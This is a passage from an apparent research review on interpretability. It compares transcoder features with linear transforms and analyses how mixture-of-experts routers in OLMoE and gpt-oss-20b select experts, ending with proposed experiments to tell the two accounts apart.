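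Suppose a transform detects the first coordinate of x, and its matrix copies the second coordinate into the first. For the input (1, 0.5) it writes (0.5, 0), and for (1, −2) it writes (−2, 0). A transcoder feature that detected the first coordinate would write the same vector for both inputs.

The team was motivated by addition, which transcoders described with a separate feature for each pair of digits, such as "6 + 9", as if the model used a lookup table. But if a model represents numbers as positions on circles, adding 4 rotates the other number's position on the period-10 circle by 144°, whatever that number is. A rotation is a linear map, so ten transforms, one for each digit to be added, could replace the 55 features for pairs of digits.

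On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, when both had the same average number of active units. This comparison favors the transforms, because each one can write to many more dimensions than a feature can. The transforms' ranks ranged from 32 to 512, with an average of about 83, and the high-rank ones were active more often. Ten active transforms can therefore write to hundreds of dimensions, compared with only ten for ten features. The team also acknowledges that poor tuning may have held back the largest transcoders.

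In an 18-layer model, the transforms' Jacobians were also much closer to the original layer's than the transcoders' were. This gap is partly a result of the transcoder's design, since its Jacobian can't have a higher rank than its number of active features. But the closer match still means that transforms better capture how the layer responds to small changes in its input, which was a weakness of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested.

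The contexts in which a transform is active are about as easy to identify as those for a transcoder feature. For example, one transform was active on Spanish text. It is harder to interpret what a transform does. Lindsey and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly, but these connections were hard to interpret. Attribution graphs in which each edge was labelled with the transforms that carried it worked better. Some of these labels added little information, as when a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. They describe the work as preliminary.

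### Which features does a router respond to?

Mixture-of-experts models allow a more direct test, because their routes are explicit. A router scores expert i by taking the dot product of its input x with a vector rᵢ. If x is a sum of features with directions dⱼ and strengths zⱼ, the score is

rᵢ · x = z₁(rᵢ · d₁) + z₂(rᵢ · d₂) + …

Each feature raises or lowers an expert's score by the feature's strength times a fixed weight. Any one of several unrelated features can be enough to select the same expert.

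*RouterInterp* tested whether this happens in OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert, the researchers found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would pick it. They then sorted the descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in one late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Twenty random features would fall into about 16.6, so experts have some thematic coherence. The researchers expected a single cluster if each expert had one domain. That prediction is too strict, since a broad domain such as medicine could cover several clusters, but even a domain that covered five couldn't account for an average of about 11.

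The researchers suggest two reasons why routers would group unrelated features. Features that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert, as in the toy models of superposition. Training also pushes routers to spread each batch of text evenly over the experts, so if a batch covers few subjects, similar tokens have to go to different experts. The second reason seems weak for OLMoE, whose batches contain four million tokens and probably cover many subjects.

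A language model wrote a description of each expert from examples grouped by feature, using 45 features per expert. Each group included some examples that were sent to the expert and some that were not. A second language model then used the description to predict which new passages contained tokens sent to the expert.

| Basis of the description | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
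| The expert's most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert's output is largest (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Features help, and the benefit does not come only from having a language model write the descriptions, since descriptions based on ordinary passages sent to the expert scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.49 for those based on features. But 0.49 is a poor score for predicting a route. Some of the loss comes from putting the features into words, since a classifier that used the features directly reached 0.73. The quality of the dictionary also matters. In the gpt-oss layer that the autoencoders reconstructed worst, a classifier based on neurons predicted routes better than one based on features.

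The study explains what selects an expert but not what the expert then does. One expert was active for both C++ preprocessor directives and mentions of herbs and spices. It might perform two unrelated computations, or the two kinds of text might need the same operation. The study does not determine which.

### Telling the accounts apart

A feature account is better for questions about content, such as what information reaches a layer and what the layer adds. A routing account is better for questions about how a layer responds: how the output would change if the input changed, when a direction stops having its usual effect, and which weights the model could skip. If a model ignores a warning, for example, features could show whether a layer received the warning, and routing could show why that layer's output didn't change.

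The accounts compete only where one claims to make the other unnecessary. Four experiments could test such claims:

- **Change one feature's strength.** If directions are enough, the layer's output should keep changing in the same direction as the feature gets stronger. If regions matter, the direction of change should shift where groups of neurons turn on or off.
- **Combine familiar features in new ways.** Researchers could measure how a layer responds to Spanish text and to medical text, then predict its response to Spanish medical text. If simple rules for combining features work, features organise the regions. If each combination needs its own rule, a list of features leaves out most of what the layer does.
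- **Swap on/off patterns.** Researchers could process one input with the pattern from another. If the pattern carries most of the content, the output should resemble that of the second input. Balogh's finding that full activations predict the size of a layer's output better than on/off values do suggests that patterns alone won't be enough, at least in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.
- **Change the control in the distillation test.** One set of artificial inputs could recombine dictionary features at random, and another could add noise to the centres of real clusters. If sparse students keep their advantage only on the first set, they depend on features that can be recombined. If they keep it only on the second, they depend on clusters.
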